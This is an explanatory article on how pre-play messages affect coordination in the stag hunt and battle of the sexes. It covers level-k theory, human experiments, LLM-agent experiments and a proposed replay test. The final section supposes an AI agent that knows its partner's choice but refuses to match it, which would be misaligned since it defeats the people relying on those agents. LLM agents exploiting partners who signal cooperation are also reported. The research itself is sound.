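A level-0 player knows which actions are available but not their payoffs. They pick an action at random, announce it truthfully if allowed to speak, and ignore the partner's announcement, since another person's plans are little use to someone who doesn't understand the game. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. It may be that no one actually plays at level 0 and that level-1 players only imagine such partners. According to Crawford, estimates usually put few people or none at level 0 and most at levels 1, 2 and 3.

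Two more rules deal with messages. When players would earn the same whatever they announced, they tell the truth, or choose a message at random if they can't yet predict what they will do. Players who receive an unexpected message assume that it came from the highest level below their own that could have sent it. Any gain from lying outweighs the preference for truth, but Ellingsen and Östling note that without this preference, messages would have no effect in their model.

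The model also makes predictions for play without messages. In Aumann's stag hunt, hare is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random, so level 1 players hunt hare. Level 2 players expect this and also hunt hare, as do players at all higher levels. In battle of the sexes with match payoffs of 3 and 1, level 1 players expect 1.5 from going to their own favourite and 0.5 from going to their partner's, so they choose their own. Level 2 players expect this and choose their partner's favourite, level 3 players choose their own, and so on. A pair matches if one player is at an odd level and the other at an even one. With two-thirds of players at odd levels, 44% of pairs match, and with half, 50% do. Crawford uses this to explain how people can match about as often as in the mixed equilibrium, or somewhat more often, without randomising.

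### The four combinations

Suppose Ann is a level-1 sender in the stag hunt. She thinks Ben will choose at random no matter what she announces, so she is 50% confident that he will hunt stag. To hunt stag herself, she needs 80% confidence with the 1992 payoffs and 87.5% with Aumann's, so she plans to hunt hare and truthfully announces it. If Pat is a level-1 sender in battle of the sexes, Pat is also 50% confident that the partner will go to the fight, but needs only 25% confidence to go there. Pat therefore announces the fight and goes to it. A sender who doesn't expect to influence anyone makes the useful announcement in battle of the sexes but the unhelpful one in the stag hunt.

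Level-1 receivers believe the message and act on it in both games, because they think it comes from a truthful level-0 player. A level-2 sender expects this, so Ann at level 2 can announce "stag" and hunt stag, confident that Ben will join her. If Ben is also at level 2, he expects to hear "hare", but he attributes the unexpected message to a truthful level-0 sender and hunts stag.

When both players announce an action, a level-1 player won't know what to play until they see the partner's message, so they announce an action at random and then follow the partner's announcement. A level-2 player expects the partner to follow their announcement, so they announce the action that leads to the best outcome and play it whatever the partner announces.

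| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, one-way sender | Announces and plays hare | Announces and plays stag |
| Stag hunt, one-way receiver | Follows the message | Follows the message |
| Stag hunt, two-way | Announces at random, then follows the partner's message | Announces and plays stag |
| Battle of the sexes, one-way sender | Announces and plays own favourite | Announces and plays own favourite |
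| Battle of the sexes, one-way receiver | Follows the message | Follows the message |
| Battle of the sexes, two-way | Announces at random, then follows the partner's message | Announces and plays own favourite |

Two level-1 players who both speak can end up swapping plans. If Ann says "stag" and Ben says "hare", Ann switches to hare and Ben to stag. Two level-2 players both choose stag in the stag hunt, but in battle of the sexes each goes to their own favourite, so they never meet.

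### Applying the model to the 1992 stag hunt

Suppose nobody is at level 0 and a share *p* of players are at level 1. With one-way messages, a pair reaches joint stag if the sender is at level 2 or above, and joint hare otherwise. The rate of joint stag is then 1 − *p*, so the 53% observed in 1992 implies that 47% of players were at level 1.

With two-way messages, a pair can fail only if both players are at level 1. Their random announcements make all four outcomes equally likely, so even these pairs reach joint stag a quarter of the time. The overall rate is therefore

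1 − ¾*p*².

At *p* = 0.47, about 22% of pairs consist of two level-1 players, and three-quarters of those pairs fail to reach joint stag, so the model predicts joint stag in about 83% of all pairs, compared with the observed 90%. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because the model describes how people play a game that is new to them, while both observed rates come from late rounds, after participants had learned from one another.

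No value of *p* reproduces the whole gap between the protocols. The predicted gap, *p* − ¾*p*², is largest when two-thirds of players are at level 1. One-way messages then produce 33% joint stag and two-way messages 67%, a difference of 33 percentage points, compared with the observed 37. Practice doesn't readily explain the shortfall either. Ellingsen and Östling suggest that experience may lead people to think further ahead, which should make joint stag more common, but with one-way messages it became rarer in the later rounds.

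Two-way messages raise average payoffs over one-way messages by less than the rates of joint stag suggest. In the model, every failure after a one-way message is joint hare, which pays each player 800 points, but two-thirds of the failures after two-way messages are mismatches, which pay an average of 400. At *p* = 0.47, players average 906 points with one-way messages and 923 with two-way messages. If more than 4/7 of players were at level 1, one-way messages would give higher average payoffs despite producing less joint stag. For Aumann's payoffs, the threshold is 2/3.

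### Why two-way messages still fall short in battle of the sexes

With one-way messages in battle of the sexes, all pairs without a level-0 player match on the sender's favourite. With two-way messages, the outcome depends on the two players' levels. A level-3 player expects a level-2 partner to insist on its own favourite, so it announces the partner's favourite and goes there. Two level-2 players fail to match because both insist, and two level-3 players fail because both give way. Two level-1 players match half the time. All other pairs drawn from these three levels match. The highest coordination rate that any mix of these levels can give is 75%, with half the players at level 1 and a quarter at each of the others.

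Thinking further ahead doesn't solve the problem. Two players can coordinate only by taking different roles, but from level 2 up, players at the same level always send the same kind of message, respond to it in the same way and end up in the same role.

To see how far one mix of levels can account for both games, suppose that 40% of players are at level 1 and 60% at level 2. The observed figures below are the averages that Ellingsen and Östling give for the 1989 and 1992 experiments.

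| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes, no messages | 48% | 48% |
| Battle of the sexes, one-way | 100% | 95% |
| Battle of the sexes, two-way | 56% | 55% |
| Joint stag, no messages | 0% | 0% |
| Joint stag, one-way | 60% | 53% |
| Joint stag, two-way | 88% | 91% |

The match is close, but this mix was chosen to fit the figures and contains no level-3 players, although estimates usually find some. Moving 20% of all players from level 2 to level 3 raises the predicted rate for two-way messages in battle of the sexes to 72% and leaves the other five predictions unchanged. The model can produce the observed pattern, but the data don't show that people reasoned this way.

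Crawford finds that more rounds of two-way messages raise the coordination rate, but never to 100%. He expects the rate to exceed the equilibrium rate for any number of rounds, unless the players' preferences are very close. This could help explain why pairs with three rounds of messages in the 1989 experiment did better than Farrell's model predicts for match payoffs of 3 and 1.

*Let's talk it over* also argues that the players' "agreements" do not reflect a full meeting of minds. Suppose that Pat is at level 2, Chris is at level 3 and both announce the fight. Both then go to the fight, but Pat is mistaken about why Chris does. Pat believes that Chris chose a message at random and will now follow Pat's, when in fact Chris expected Pat to insist and decided to give way before hearing anything.

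### When both players think at least two steps ahead

In the stag hunt, two players at level 2 or above always reach joint stag, whether messages are one-way or two-way. The advantage of a second message in this model therefore comes entirely from pairs that include a level-1 player. In battle of the sexes, one-way messages still do better at these levels, because two players who both insist on their preferred outcome fail to coordinate.

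This result depends on what players think of each other as well as on how far ahead they think. A level-2 sender in the stag hunt is certain that the receiver will follow, so has none of the doubts that made Ann hesitate earlier. Ellingsen and Östling relax this assumption in *Appendix 3* (2008), an online supplement to their article, by using a cognitive hierarchy model. Players in this model believe that their partners come from a mixture of all lower levels, in proportions that depend on the average number of steps that people in the population think ahead.

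Suppose that this average is 1 and that Ann, at level 3, is the sender in Aumann's game. She thinks that 40% of possible partners are at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 20% at level 2. If she announces "stag", she expects half of the level-0 players and all the others to hunt stag, or 80% in total. That is below the 87.5% she needs to hunt stag herself, so she hunts hare. She still announces "stag", because hunting hare earns her 8 if her partner hunts stag but only 7 if her partner also hunts hare.

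Now suppose Ben, also at level 3, receives that message. He thinks it could come from a level-0 sender who means it or a level-2 sender doing what Ann does, and in this example the two are equally likely. With only 50% confidence in the message, he hunts hare too. According to the supplement, players at level 3 and above behave this way whenever the average is between 0.547 and 1.646. Aumann thought a rational hare hunter would do the same. All players at level 2 and above honour and trust one-way announcements of "stag" only if the average exceeds 3.

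Two-way messages work much better for players with these doubts. If Ann announces "stag" and hears "stag" back, she can be sure that both will play stag, because a level-0 partner will do as announced and a partner at level 1 or 2 will follow her message. If a level-0 partner has picked hare, she learns this from the partner's message. The second message is therefore still valuable to people who think several steps ahead but suspect that their partners may not.

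Ellingsen and Östling cite some direct evidence for this cautious way of playing from a 2005 stag hunt experiment by Anthony Burton, Graham Loomes and Martin Sefton, who collected complete plans from some participants. By far the most common plan was to announce "stag" and hunt it only if the partner announced it as well. In the basic level-k model, only half of the level-1 players should do this. In the cognitive hierarchy model, everyone at level 2 or above should, if the average level is below 7.

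Ellingsen and Östling also extend their level-k analysis to groups in which the lowest choice determines how well everyone does, as in the nine-player minimum game. If everyone speaks, level-1 players choose the lowest number they hear. Players at level 2 and above announce the highest number and choose the lowest number that the others announce, so a group of only such players reaches the best outcome. If even one member can't speak, level-1 players treat that member's choice as random and may no longer follow the messages. Higher-level players then can't rely on others to follow their messages. This fits Roberto Weber and colleagues' finding that coordination improved as more of the group spoke.

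### Games in which messages do harm

Messages can lower average payoffs in some versions of chicken. In one of Ellingsen and Östling's examples, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1. Mutual cooperation pays 2.5 each and mutual defection pays nothing. Without messages, levels 1 and 3 cooperate and level 2 defects. If a fifth of players are at level 2, 64% of pairs cooperate on both sides and the average payoff is 2.24. One-way messages lead every pair to take different roles, which reduces the average to 2. (The model makes no clear prediction for the Pittsburgh version of chicken, because cooperating and defecting there pay the same against a random partner.)

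Two-way messages can also disrupt a game that people would play well without them. If stag is both the payoff-dominant and the risk-dominant action, level-1 players choose it when neither can send a message. When both can, two level-1 players announce actions at random and each plays the action the other announced, so they mismatch half the time.

Sometimes the harm comes from deception. In the game below, Ann always earns more from W than from X. Ben does best by choosing Y if he expects Ann to choose W, and Z if he expects her to choose X.

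| | Ben: Y | Ben: Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: W** | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Ann: X** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without messages, Ann chooses W and Ben chooses Y if both are at level 1 or above. If Ann can announce an action and is at level 2, she says "X" but plays W. If Ben is at level 1 or 2, he believes her and chooses Z, so he gets nothing and she gets 4. Their combined payoff falls from 5 to 4. If Ben is at level 3, he ignores the message and chooses Y, so they play W and Y again.

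Ellingsen and Östling construct larger games in which the sender always has a new lie that somewhat less sophisticated receivers will believe. In a version with 15 actions, players need at least 12 steps of reasoning to be sure of reaching equilibrium with one-way messages, but only one step without them. Few people, if any, think that far ahead, so players in such a game would coordinate better if they couldn't communicate.

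### Testing what people believe

Actions give only indirect evidence about the model, because very different beliefs can lead to the same choice. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018) tested one-way messages about intentions in eight games that participants played only once. Participants used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. The messages significantly affected beliefs and behaviour, even in games that players could solve by repeatedly ruling out actions that were worse whatever the partner did.

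This is a problem for theories in which everyone is certain that everyone else is rational, because a message should then be unnecessary in such games. Ellingsen and Östling had earlier given an example of why a message might matter. One player can take a safe 10 or try for 11, but trying for 11 yields nothing if the partner chooses an action that is always worse for the partner. A rational partner would never choose that action, but few people would risk 10 to gain 1 if they had any real doubt about the partner's rationality. A level 1 player takes the safe 10 when there are no messages, but tries for 11 after the partner announces the sensible action.

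Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model together explained many, but not all, of the patterns that Ellingsen and colleagues observed. Sophisticated behaviour by senders was especially hard to reconcile with existing models. This is a problem for explaining one-way messages, because the senders' reasoning mostly determines whether a pair reaches joint stag.

### What equilibrium explains and what it leaves open

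In battle of the sexes, equilibrium analysis explains the success of one-way messages and part of the benefit of two-way messages. In the stag hunt, it is consistent with both players choosing stag 53% of the time after one-way messages and 90% after two-way messages, but it does not explain the difference. The level-k model does. When only one player sends a message, a level-1 sender leads the pair to hare, but when both send messages, a level-1 player who hears "stag" also plays stag.

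The basic level-k model, however, is not sensitive enough to the size of the payoffs. Its predictions depend on whether stag or hare is risk-dominant, but not on how risky stag is or how much a hare hunter gains by misleading the partner. It therefore predicts the same rate of joint stag in all three Manchester games if the mix of levels is the same. Even if every player were at level 1, the predicted rate with two-way messages would be 25%, but the observed rate was below 20% in both the 900 and the 700 game.

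The 2005 experiment by Burton and colleagues is a more direct challenge to the model because it compared both protocols. With payoffs somewhat different from those of 1992, 52% of pairs reached joint stag after one-way messages but only 34% did after two-way messages. If all players are level 1 or above and some are level 1, the model predicts more joint stag with two-way messages than with one-way messages. From a one-way rate of 52%, it would predict a two-way rate of about 83%.

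Play without messages is also less uniform than the model implies. In Barcelona, most choices in the first two rounds were stag, although hare was risk-dominant in all three versions of the game. Under the model, players at level 1 and above would have chosen hare. Experience from later rounds can't explain these early choices.

After enough practice, equilibrium may describe behaviour better than any fixed mix of levels. Crawford reports that people who can learn from clear precedents almost always converge to some equilibrium. Their initial reasoning may still influence which equilibrium they reach. To separate the effects of reasoning and learning, experimenters would need to record what people do and believe before their first play, then follow the same people as they learn.

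## Experiments with language-model agents that talk before they play

Researchers have begun to run these games with agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The experimenter describes the game in a written instruction, called a prompt, and the model replies with a message and then an action. An experimenter can start every pair with no memory of earlier games, record every word they exchange, and change a single sentence of the prompt. No money changes hands, so points matter to an agent only insofar as the prompt tells it to pursue them. Unlike a hundred pairs of students, a hundred pairs of agents may be one model answering the same prompt 200 times, with differences that come from randomness in how it picks its words.

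### Stag hunt and snowdrift with simultaneous messages

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, or harmony, a game in which one action is always better. The prompts gave the payoffs but not the game's name, and set the game in one of six contexts, such as business or international relations. In half of the pairs, each agent wrote a one-sentence message before every round. The software asked one agent first but held its message back until the other had written, so neither could reply to the other within the round. The experiment had 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, context and message condition, or 19,200 pairs in all.

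In their stag hunt, joint stag paid 5 each and joint hare paid 1 each. After a mismatch, the hare hunter got 3 and the stag hunter got nothing. Stag is the better choice for an agent that puts the chance of its partner choosing stag above one-third, so joint stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The threshold in the 1992 game was 80%, so players needed much more assurance that their partner would choose stag.

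In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow, and each would rather the other dug. Here each player got 3 if both dug. If only one dug, the digger got 1 and the other got 5, and if neither dug, both got nothing. This is a form of chicken, and in both of its pure equilibria one player digs and the other doesn't.

Lorè and colleagues report the averages below. The figures for single models are calculated from the payoffs and action rates they give.

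| Model | Joint stag, no messages | Joint stag, two-way | Different roles in snowdrift, no messages | Different roles in snowdrift, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 88% | 13% | 10% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 28% | 79% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 87% | 36% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 75% | 76% | 33% | 25% |
| Average | 56% | 83% | 27% | 18% |

The average gain of 27 percentage points in the stag hunt comes almost entirely from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 88% of Qwen agents and 66% of Granite agents in the stag hunt changed their action after every round. They alternated even more often in the harmony game, where they had no reason to leave the better action, so fear of being let down can't explain it. Lorè and colleagues think the models may tend not to repeat the last action on record. Messages helped by mostly stopping the alternation, but people in stag hunt experiments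 need messages because they fear being let down.

Falcon and Gemma are closer to the human case. They chose stag 87% and 91% of the time without messages, much as people usually do when stag is risk-dominant, and messages changed little. Ellingsen and Östling's level-k model allows for two-way messages to disrupt a game of this kind, but there was no sign of that in either model's overall rate of joint stag. (Gemma did change its action more often with messages when the prompt described a social or team setting.)

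In snowdrift, messages made all four models less likely to take different roles. Payoffs still rose, from 2.25 to 2.81 per agent per round, because the share of pairs in which neither agent dug fell from 25% to 6%. A pair earns 6 in total whether both agents dig or only one does. People in the Pittsburgh game of chicken were drawn to a similar compromise. The feigned-ignorance principle of He and colleagues also predicts that agents will not agree on roles here, because the one who digs alone gets 1, while the mixed equilibrium is worth about 1.67. Battle of the sexes has no outcome like shared digging, so the snowdrift result is a poor guide to how these models would play it.

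A message's effect may be partly unrelated to its content. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games of all four types, replaced the latest message with other text, and calculated how likely the model was to change its action from round to round. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that chance by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner. Qwen's choices therefore depended on both the content and its apparent source. For Falcon, the irrelevant sentences lowered the chance of switching as much as the real message did. For Granite, deleting the latest message made almost no difference, although messages had reduced its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Earlier messages, or the agent's own announcements, may have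 mattered more.

### Four players and one word

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests larger models on a harder stag hunt. If all four players hunt stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. Stag is worth choosing only if there is at least a 30% chance that all three others choose it. If they choose independently, a player must be about 67% sure of each, because 0.67³ ≈ 0.3. As in 1992, a hare hunter gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag", because hare yields 3 whatever the others do.

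The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Some groups contained four different models, and others contained two pairs, each from a single model family. In the games with messages, every player broadcast one word of its choice before acting. Groups played three rounds, although the printed prompt gives the number as ten. Madmoun and Lahlou don't state how many stag hunts they ran.

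Messages raised the cooperation rate from 0% to 96.7% in the groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in the groups made up of pairs. The first increase is about as large as the one two-way messages produced in 1992, and it required only one word from each player. That word was "stag" in 73% of the messages sent in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that this was because these words don't name an action, and "hunt" is especially unhelpful because it appears in both choices, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare".

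Similar training may explain why the two kinds of group differed without messages. Models from the same family may make similar choices, which helps in a stag hunt but not in battle of the sexes.

Madmoun and Lahlou write that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern, with 0% cooperation in silence and 100% after one-word messages. But that test used a public goods game instead of a stag hunt. Each of four players decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a common pot, and the software multiplied the pot by four and divided it equally among them. Leaving aside a later stage in which players could pay to punish one another, contributing cost nothing, because a player got one token back for each token put in. The test therefore shows only that these models followed a signal when doing so was free. When the multiplier was 1.6, so that contributing did cost something, messages among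 the original four models raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128. Agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment, much as stag hunters in the Manchester 900 game lost out to partners who had also announced "stag".

### Who hears whom

The follow-up, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), kept the four-player game and the one-word messages but varied which messages each player could see. The main experiments used the same four models, with 20 games of five rounds in each condition. Every condition had messages, so the only no-message baseline is the 0% from the earlier paper.

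When everyone could see every message and the prompt was close to the original, all four agents chose stag in 77% of rounds. Individual agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 85% in the fifth. The 96.7% rate in the earlier three-round games may therefore overstate how well one-word messages work in longer games.

El Mir and colleagues then compared three patterns of communication. They used two versions of the prompt, and only one told agents which messages were hidden from them. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

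| Which messages agents saw | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw all messages | 70% | 100% |
| Each agent saw messages from two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| A central agent saw all messages, and the others saw only the central agent's | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that coordination fails because agents reason about what the hidden players may intend, not because they lack information. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because the two versions of the prompt differed in other ways. Agents that knew of the limits also read the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which invites doubt. The other prompt left out the number of players and hid the past actions of anyone whose messages the agent couldn't see. An agent that sees two messages and doesn't know a fourth player exists has no reason to worry about a missing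 message.

The top row shows how much the wording may matter. Nobody's messages were hidden in either version, yet the rates were 70% and 100%, so restricted communication can't explain the 30-point gap. Some of the gap may be chance, since each condition had only 20 games and the 70% has a margin of error of 15 points either way.

Still, the results for agents that knew of the limits fit what assurance requires, because an agent that knows it has not heard from another player lacks evidence about that player. Roberto Weber and colleagues found a similar pattern among people. The arrangement with a central agent comes closest to a one-way protocol, because three of the four players receive a single message. But it is not truly one-way, because all four players send a word and the central agent sees all four.

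El Mir and colleagues also ran games in which some players were unreliable. One player hunting hare is enough to make the hunt fail, so these groups reached joint stag rarely or never. Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly gave up on stag after being let down, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting it. Further tests that included GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results on the effect of who hears whom. How far an announcement of "stag" reassures an agent depends partly on the model, so it is risky to generalise from one group of models to another.

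### Battle of the sexes

The evidence on battle of the sexes is much thinner. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, used a version that paid 10 to the player who preferred the match, 7 to the other, and nothing for a mismatch. The conflict is milder than in the human experiments. Players match 48% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and in Farrell's model one round of simultaneous announcements raises the rate to 71%.

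Both agents in a game ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish but did not include its partner's description. Buscemi and colleagues ran the game in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, for one round or ten, with or without telling the agents how many rounds to expect. They repeated each combination ten times with messages and ten times without. They report 1,420 games in total, but their count of decisions implies 1,440.

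Before each round of the games with messages, each agent wrote one free-text message and could read the other's before choosing. Buscemi and colleagues don't say whether the second agent could see the first agent's message while writing its own. This matters because taking turns works much better than simultaneous announcements when people play this game.

Overall, messages reduced coordination. Without them, pairs of GPT-4o agents mismatched almost every time at the start of a ten-round game but matched moderately often by the end. With messages, they improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama pairs improved a little over the ten rounds without messages but got slightly worse with them. Llama agents also earned slightly less with messages in many of the English and Arabic games, though they earned as much or more in Vietnamese. Pairs that included selfish agents earned less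 than cooperative pairs.

The early mismatches make sense because two copies of a model that read mirror-image prompts are likely to reason alike. Both will then insist or both will give way, and they can do much worse than two players who randomise. Over ten rounds, a pair can use its shared record to settle into a pattern, such as staying with the first match or taking turns.

It is less clear why messages hindered coordination. Each agent may have argued for its own favourite outcome, causing the deadlock seen in human pairs, but Buscemi and colleagues analysed the length and vocabulary of the messages, not what they proposed. Short messages don't explain the result, since in the ten-round English games GPT-4o's averaged about 500 characters and Llama's about 675. Free conversation helped people in Hu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people in a conversation can reply to each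 other several times before choosing, while these agents had one message each per round.

The result also calls for caution because the margins of error are wide, as expected with ten games per combination, and Buscemi and colleagues describe it as unstable. They show coordination only in graphs, averaged over languages and personalities that may have had opposing effects. The study gives some reason to doubt that exchanging messages helps these two models in battle of the sexes, but no estimate precise enough to compare with the 55% that people reached in 1989.

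### Whether agents use the messages at all

A change in behaviour after messages doesn't prove that agents respond to the messages' content, as the irrelevant sentences in the experiment by Lorè and colleagues showed. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the battle-of-the-sexes study, tested more directly whether they do by having agents exchange only numbers. The first version, published in January, covered only GPT-4o. The fuller version, published in October, added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

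Pairs played a stag hunt, snowdrift, harmony or a prisoner's dilemma, again with cooperative or selfish personalities. Depending on the condition, they exchanged ordinary English, sequences of ten numbers, or nothing. The second agent saw the first one's message before writing its own. Some agents were told to communicate through the numbers, and others were told only to output random ones. In another condition, a computer program chose the numbers. Each combination had 50 one-round games and 20 ten-round games, and the four models played 26,880 games in total.

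When GPT-4o agents had to communicate in numbers, the numbers they chose were far from random. The January paper measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every number is equally common. In the one-round stag hunt with decimal numbers, the agents' messages scored 0.50, compared with 0.96 when they tried to produce random numbers and 0.98 for the computer program's sequences. The numbers often came from the payoffs. In this game, hunting stag together paid 4, and hunting hare while the partner hunted stag paid 3. In 18 of the 50 stag hunts between a cooperative and a selfish agent, the cooperative agent sent a string of 4s and the selfish agent replied with 3s.

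Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's action depended statistically on the most frequent number in the message it had received. They ran the test separately for each model, game and pair of personalities. In one-round games, they found a dependence in 21 of 60 tests when the sender had meant to communicate, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from the computer program. Chance alone would produce about three in either case, so the agents were responding to something in each other's messages.

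That does not amount to a shared code. Buscemi and colleagues found a link just as often, in 23 of 57 tests, when the sender had only tried to produce random numbers. After the exchange of 4s and 3s described above, the cooperative agent hunted stag and hare nine times each.

Messages in ordinary English had clearer effects, but they often reduced stag hunting. In one-round games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the share of stag choices fell from 52% in silence to 35% with English messages. In the same pairing, English lowered the share from about half to 27% for Mistral Large, and from an average of 88% across the other conditions to 37% for DeepSeek-V3. The effect did not always hold in ten-round games. By the last round, GPT-4o agents in these mixed pairs hunted stag more often with English than with numbers or silence.

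Agents can coordinate better even when they hunt stag less often. In this stag hunt, joint hare paid 2 each, and hunting stag alone paid nothing. Suppose that in silence the cooperative agent always hunts stag and the selfish one always hunts hare. Half of all choices are then stag, every pair mismatches, and the average payoff is 1.5. If the selfish agent's message leads the cooperative one to switch to hare in 30% of games, the share of stag choices falls to 35%, but the average payoff rises to 1.65. How often this happened can't be determined from the reported shares, because they count individual choices rather than each pair's combined choices.

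In snowdrift, giving the two agents different personalities seems to have already broken some of the symmetry between them, as a one-way message does in battle of the sexes. Mistral Large almost always followed its assigned personality in one-round games, so a cooperative agent dug while its selfish partner waited, without any need to talk. GPT-4o's choices in one-round snowdrift also depended on personality and hardly at all on messages. The January paper had already reported this for GPT-4o, but it printed the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma for snowdrift, an error corrected in the October version.

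### Tested and untested conditions

Most of these results come from models that were no longer the strongest available by October 2026. The version of GPT-4o in the battle-of-the-sexes and number experiments dates from November 2024, and Lorè and colleagues chose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters partly because small models are cheap to run thousands of times. They also left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which developers have since improved a great deal. Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more recent, but none has played battle of the sexes in these experiments. Better reasoning may not improve coordination equally in both games. In the level-k model, it leads players to joint stag but doesn't reliably help them take different roles.

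None of the studies reviewed here tested one-way messages in either game, so they cannot show whether AI agents share the human pattern. The two-way results are also hard to compare across the games, because no study used both. An experiment to fill these gaps would have the same models play both games with no messages, one-way messages and two-way messages, using the same style of prompt throughout. It would need little new software, because if the agents already write in turn, an experimenter can make the messages one-way by not asking the second agent for one.

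| Messages | Stag hunt | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lorè and colleagues; Madmoun and Lahlou; Buscemi and colleagues, 2026 | Buscemi and colleagues, 2025 |
| One-way | Untested | Untested |
| Two-way | Simultaneous: Lorè and colleagues; Madmoun and Lahlou; El Mir and colleagues. In turn: Buscemi and colleagues, 2026 | Order not stated: Buscemi and colleagues, 2025 |

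## Using the contrast to find why AI agents failed to coordinate

Suppose two companies' AI agents have to exchange data but end up with files in different formats. Each may have preferred its own company's format, with no tie-breaker to settle which agent should give way. Or both may have preferred a newer format, but one kept the old one because it lacked assurance that the other would switch. Or one agent may have known which format the other would use and refused to match it, even though it could have.

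When AI agents fail to coordinate, the files look much the same whether the agents lacked a tie-breaker, lacked assurance, or included one that wouldn't give way. The remedies differ. A rule about who decides would supply a tie-breaker, and a round of confirmations would supply assurance, but neither would do much about an agent that won't give way. In the human experiments, one-way messages did best when people needed a tie-breaker and two-way messages did best when they needed assurance, which suggests a way to tell the cases apart. The test proposed below is based on these results, and nobody appears to have tried it on AI agents.

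### Miscoordination and conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies coordination failures by what the agents want. It uses "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. Having the same objective means preferring the same outcomes, so two agents that each want a single prize for themselves don't have the same objective, even though their positions are symmetric. The paper uses "conflict" for failures in mixed-motive settings, where the agents' objectives overlap but differ. Any outcome in these settings counts as conflict if it could be improved for one agent without making another worse off.

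By this definition, Pat and Chris are in conflict whenever they end up in different places, even if both would gladly have given way. Strictly speaking, two hunters who both settle for hare are in conflict too, because their interests diverge when one hunts stag and the other doesn't. (Hammond and colleagues do allow for miscoordination between agents whose interests are largely but not entirely shared.) Calling a failure a conflict therefore doesn't show that anyone refused to yield.

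Giving both agents the same goal makes coordination easier but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each agent cares only about their combined payoff. In battle of the sexes with match payoffs of 3 and 1, either match is then worth 4 to both agents, so neither has a reason to refuse one, but they still have to choose the same one. In the 1992 stag hunt, joint stag is worth 2,000, joint hare 1,600 and a mismatch 800. An agent should then hunt stag if it is at least 40% sure that its partner will, compared with 80% when each agent cares only about its own payoff.

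Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Although the two models shared a goal, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents with identical preferences can coordinate if one announces its action and the rest follow. If one of these models kept to its own side after such an announcement, it would look like a refusal, but the cause could be a habit from training.

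### Replaying the failure

The operator of a pair of AI agents can often restore them to an earlier state and rerun them from there, which is impossible with people. Researchers already use such replays to find which step caused an agent to fail. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns the later steps, and counts the step as a cause if at least one replacement turns failure into success. That standard is too easy to meet in a coordination game. People in the 1989 experiment matched 41% of the time without messages, and at that rate five replays would include at least one success 93% of the time even if the change had no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead measures how much resampling a step shifts the distribution of outcomes, and a test of messages needs the same kind of comparison.

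The operator restores both agents to the point just before they discussed their plans and then runs the situation many times under each of four protocols:

- no messages
- a message from agent A only
- a message from agent B only
- simultaneous messages from both.

Each message names the action the sender intends to take. Both agents know who can send messages, as the participants did in the human experiments. In the two-way protocol, the software holds back the first message until the second agent has written its own.

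The operator also has to define success before seeing the results. In the human figures, success means any match in battle of the sexes but only joint stag in the stag hunt. The operator can use one rule for both games and count a replay as a success if it leaves both agents better off than the original failure did. If Pat and Chris missed each other, meeting at either place is better for both. If one player in the 1992 game hunted stag alone, only joint stag is better for both, because joint hare pays the hare hunter the same 800 as before. To apply the rule, the operator needs to know something about what the agents want but doesn't need a full table of payoffs.

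### Reading the results

| What happens in the replays | Reading |
|---|---|
| One-way messages work best, and the agents match on whatever the speaker prefers | A tie-breaker was missing |
| Two-way messages work best, and one-way successes have the same outcome whoever speaks | Assurance was missing |
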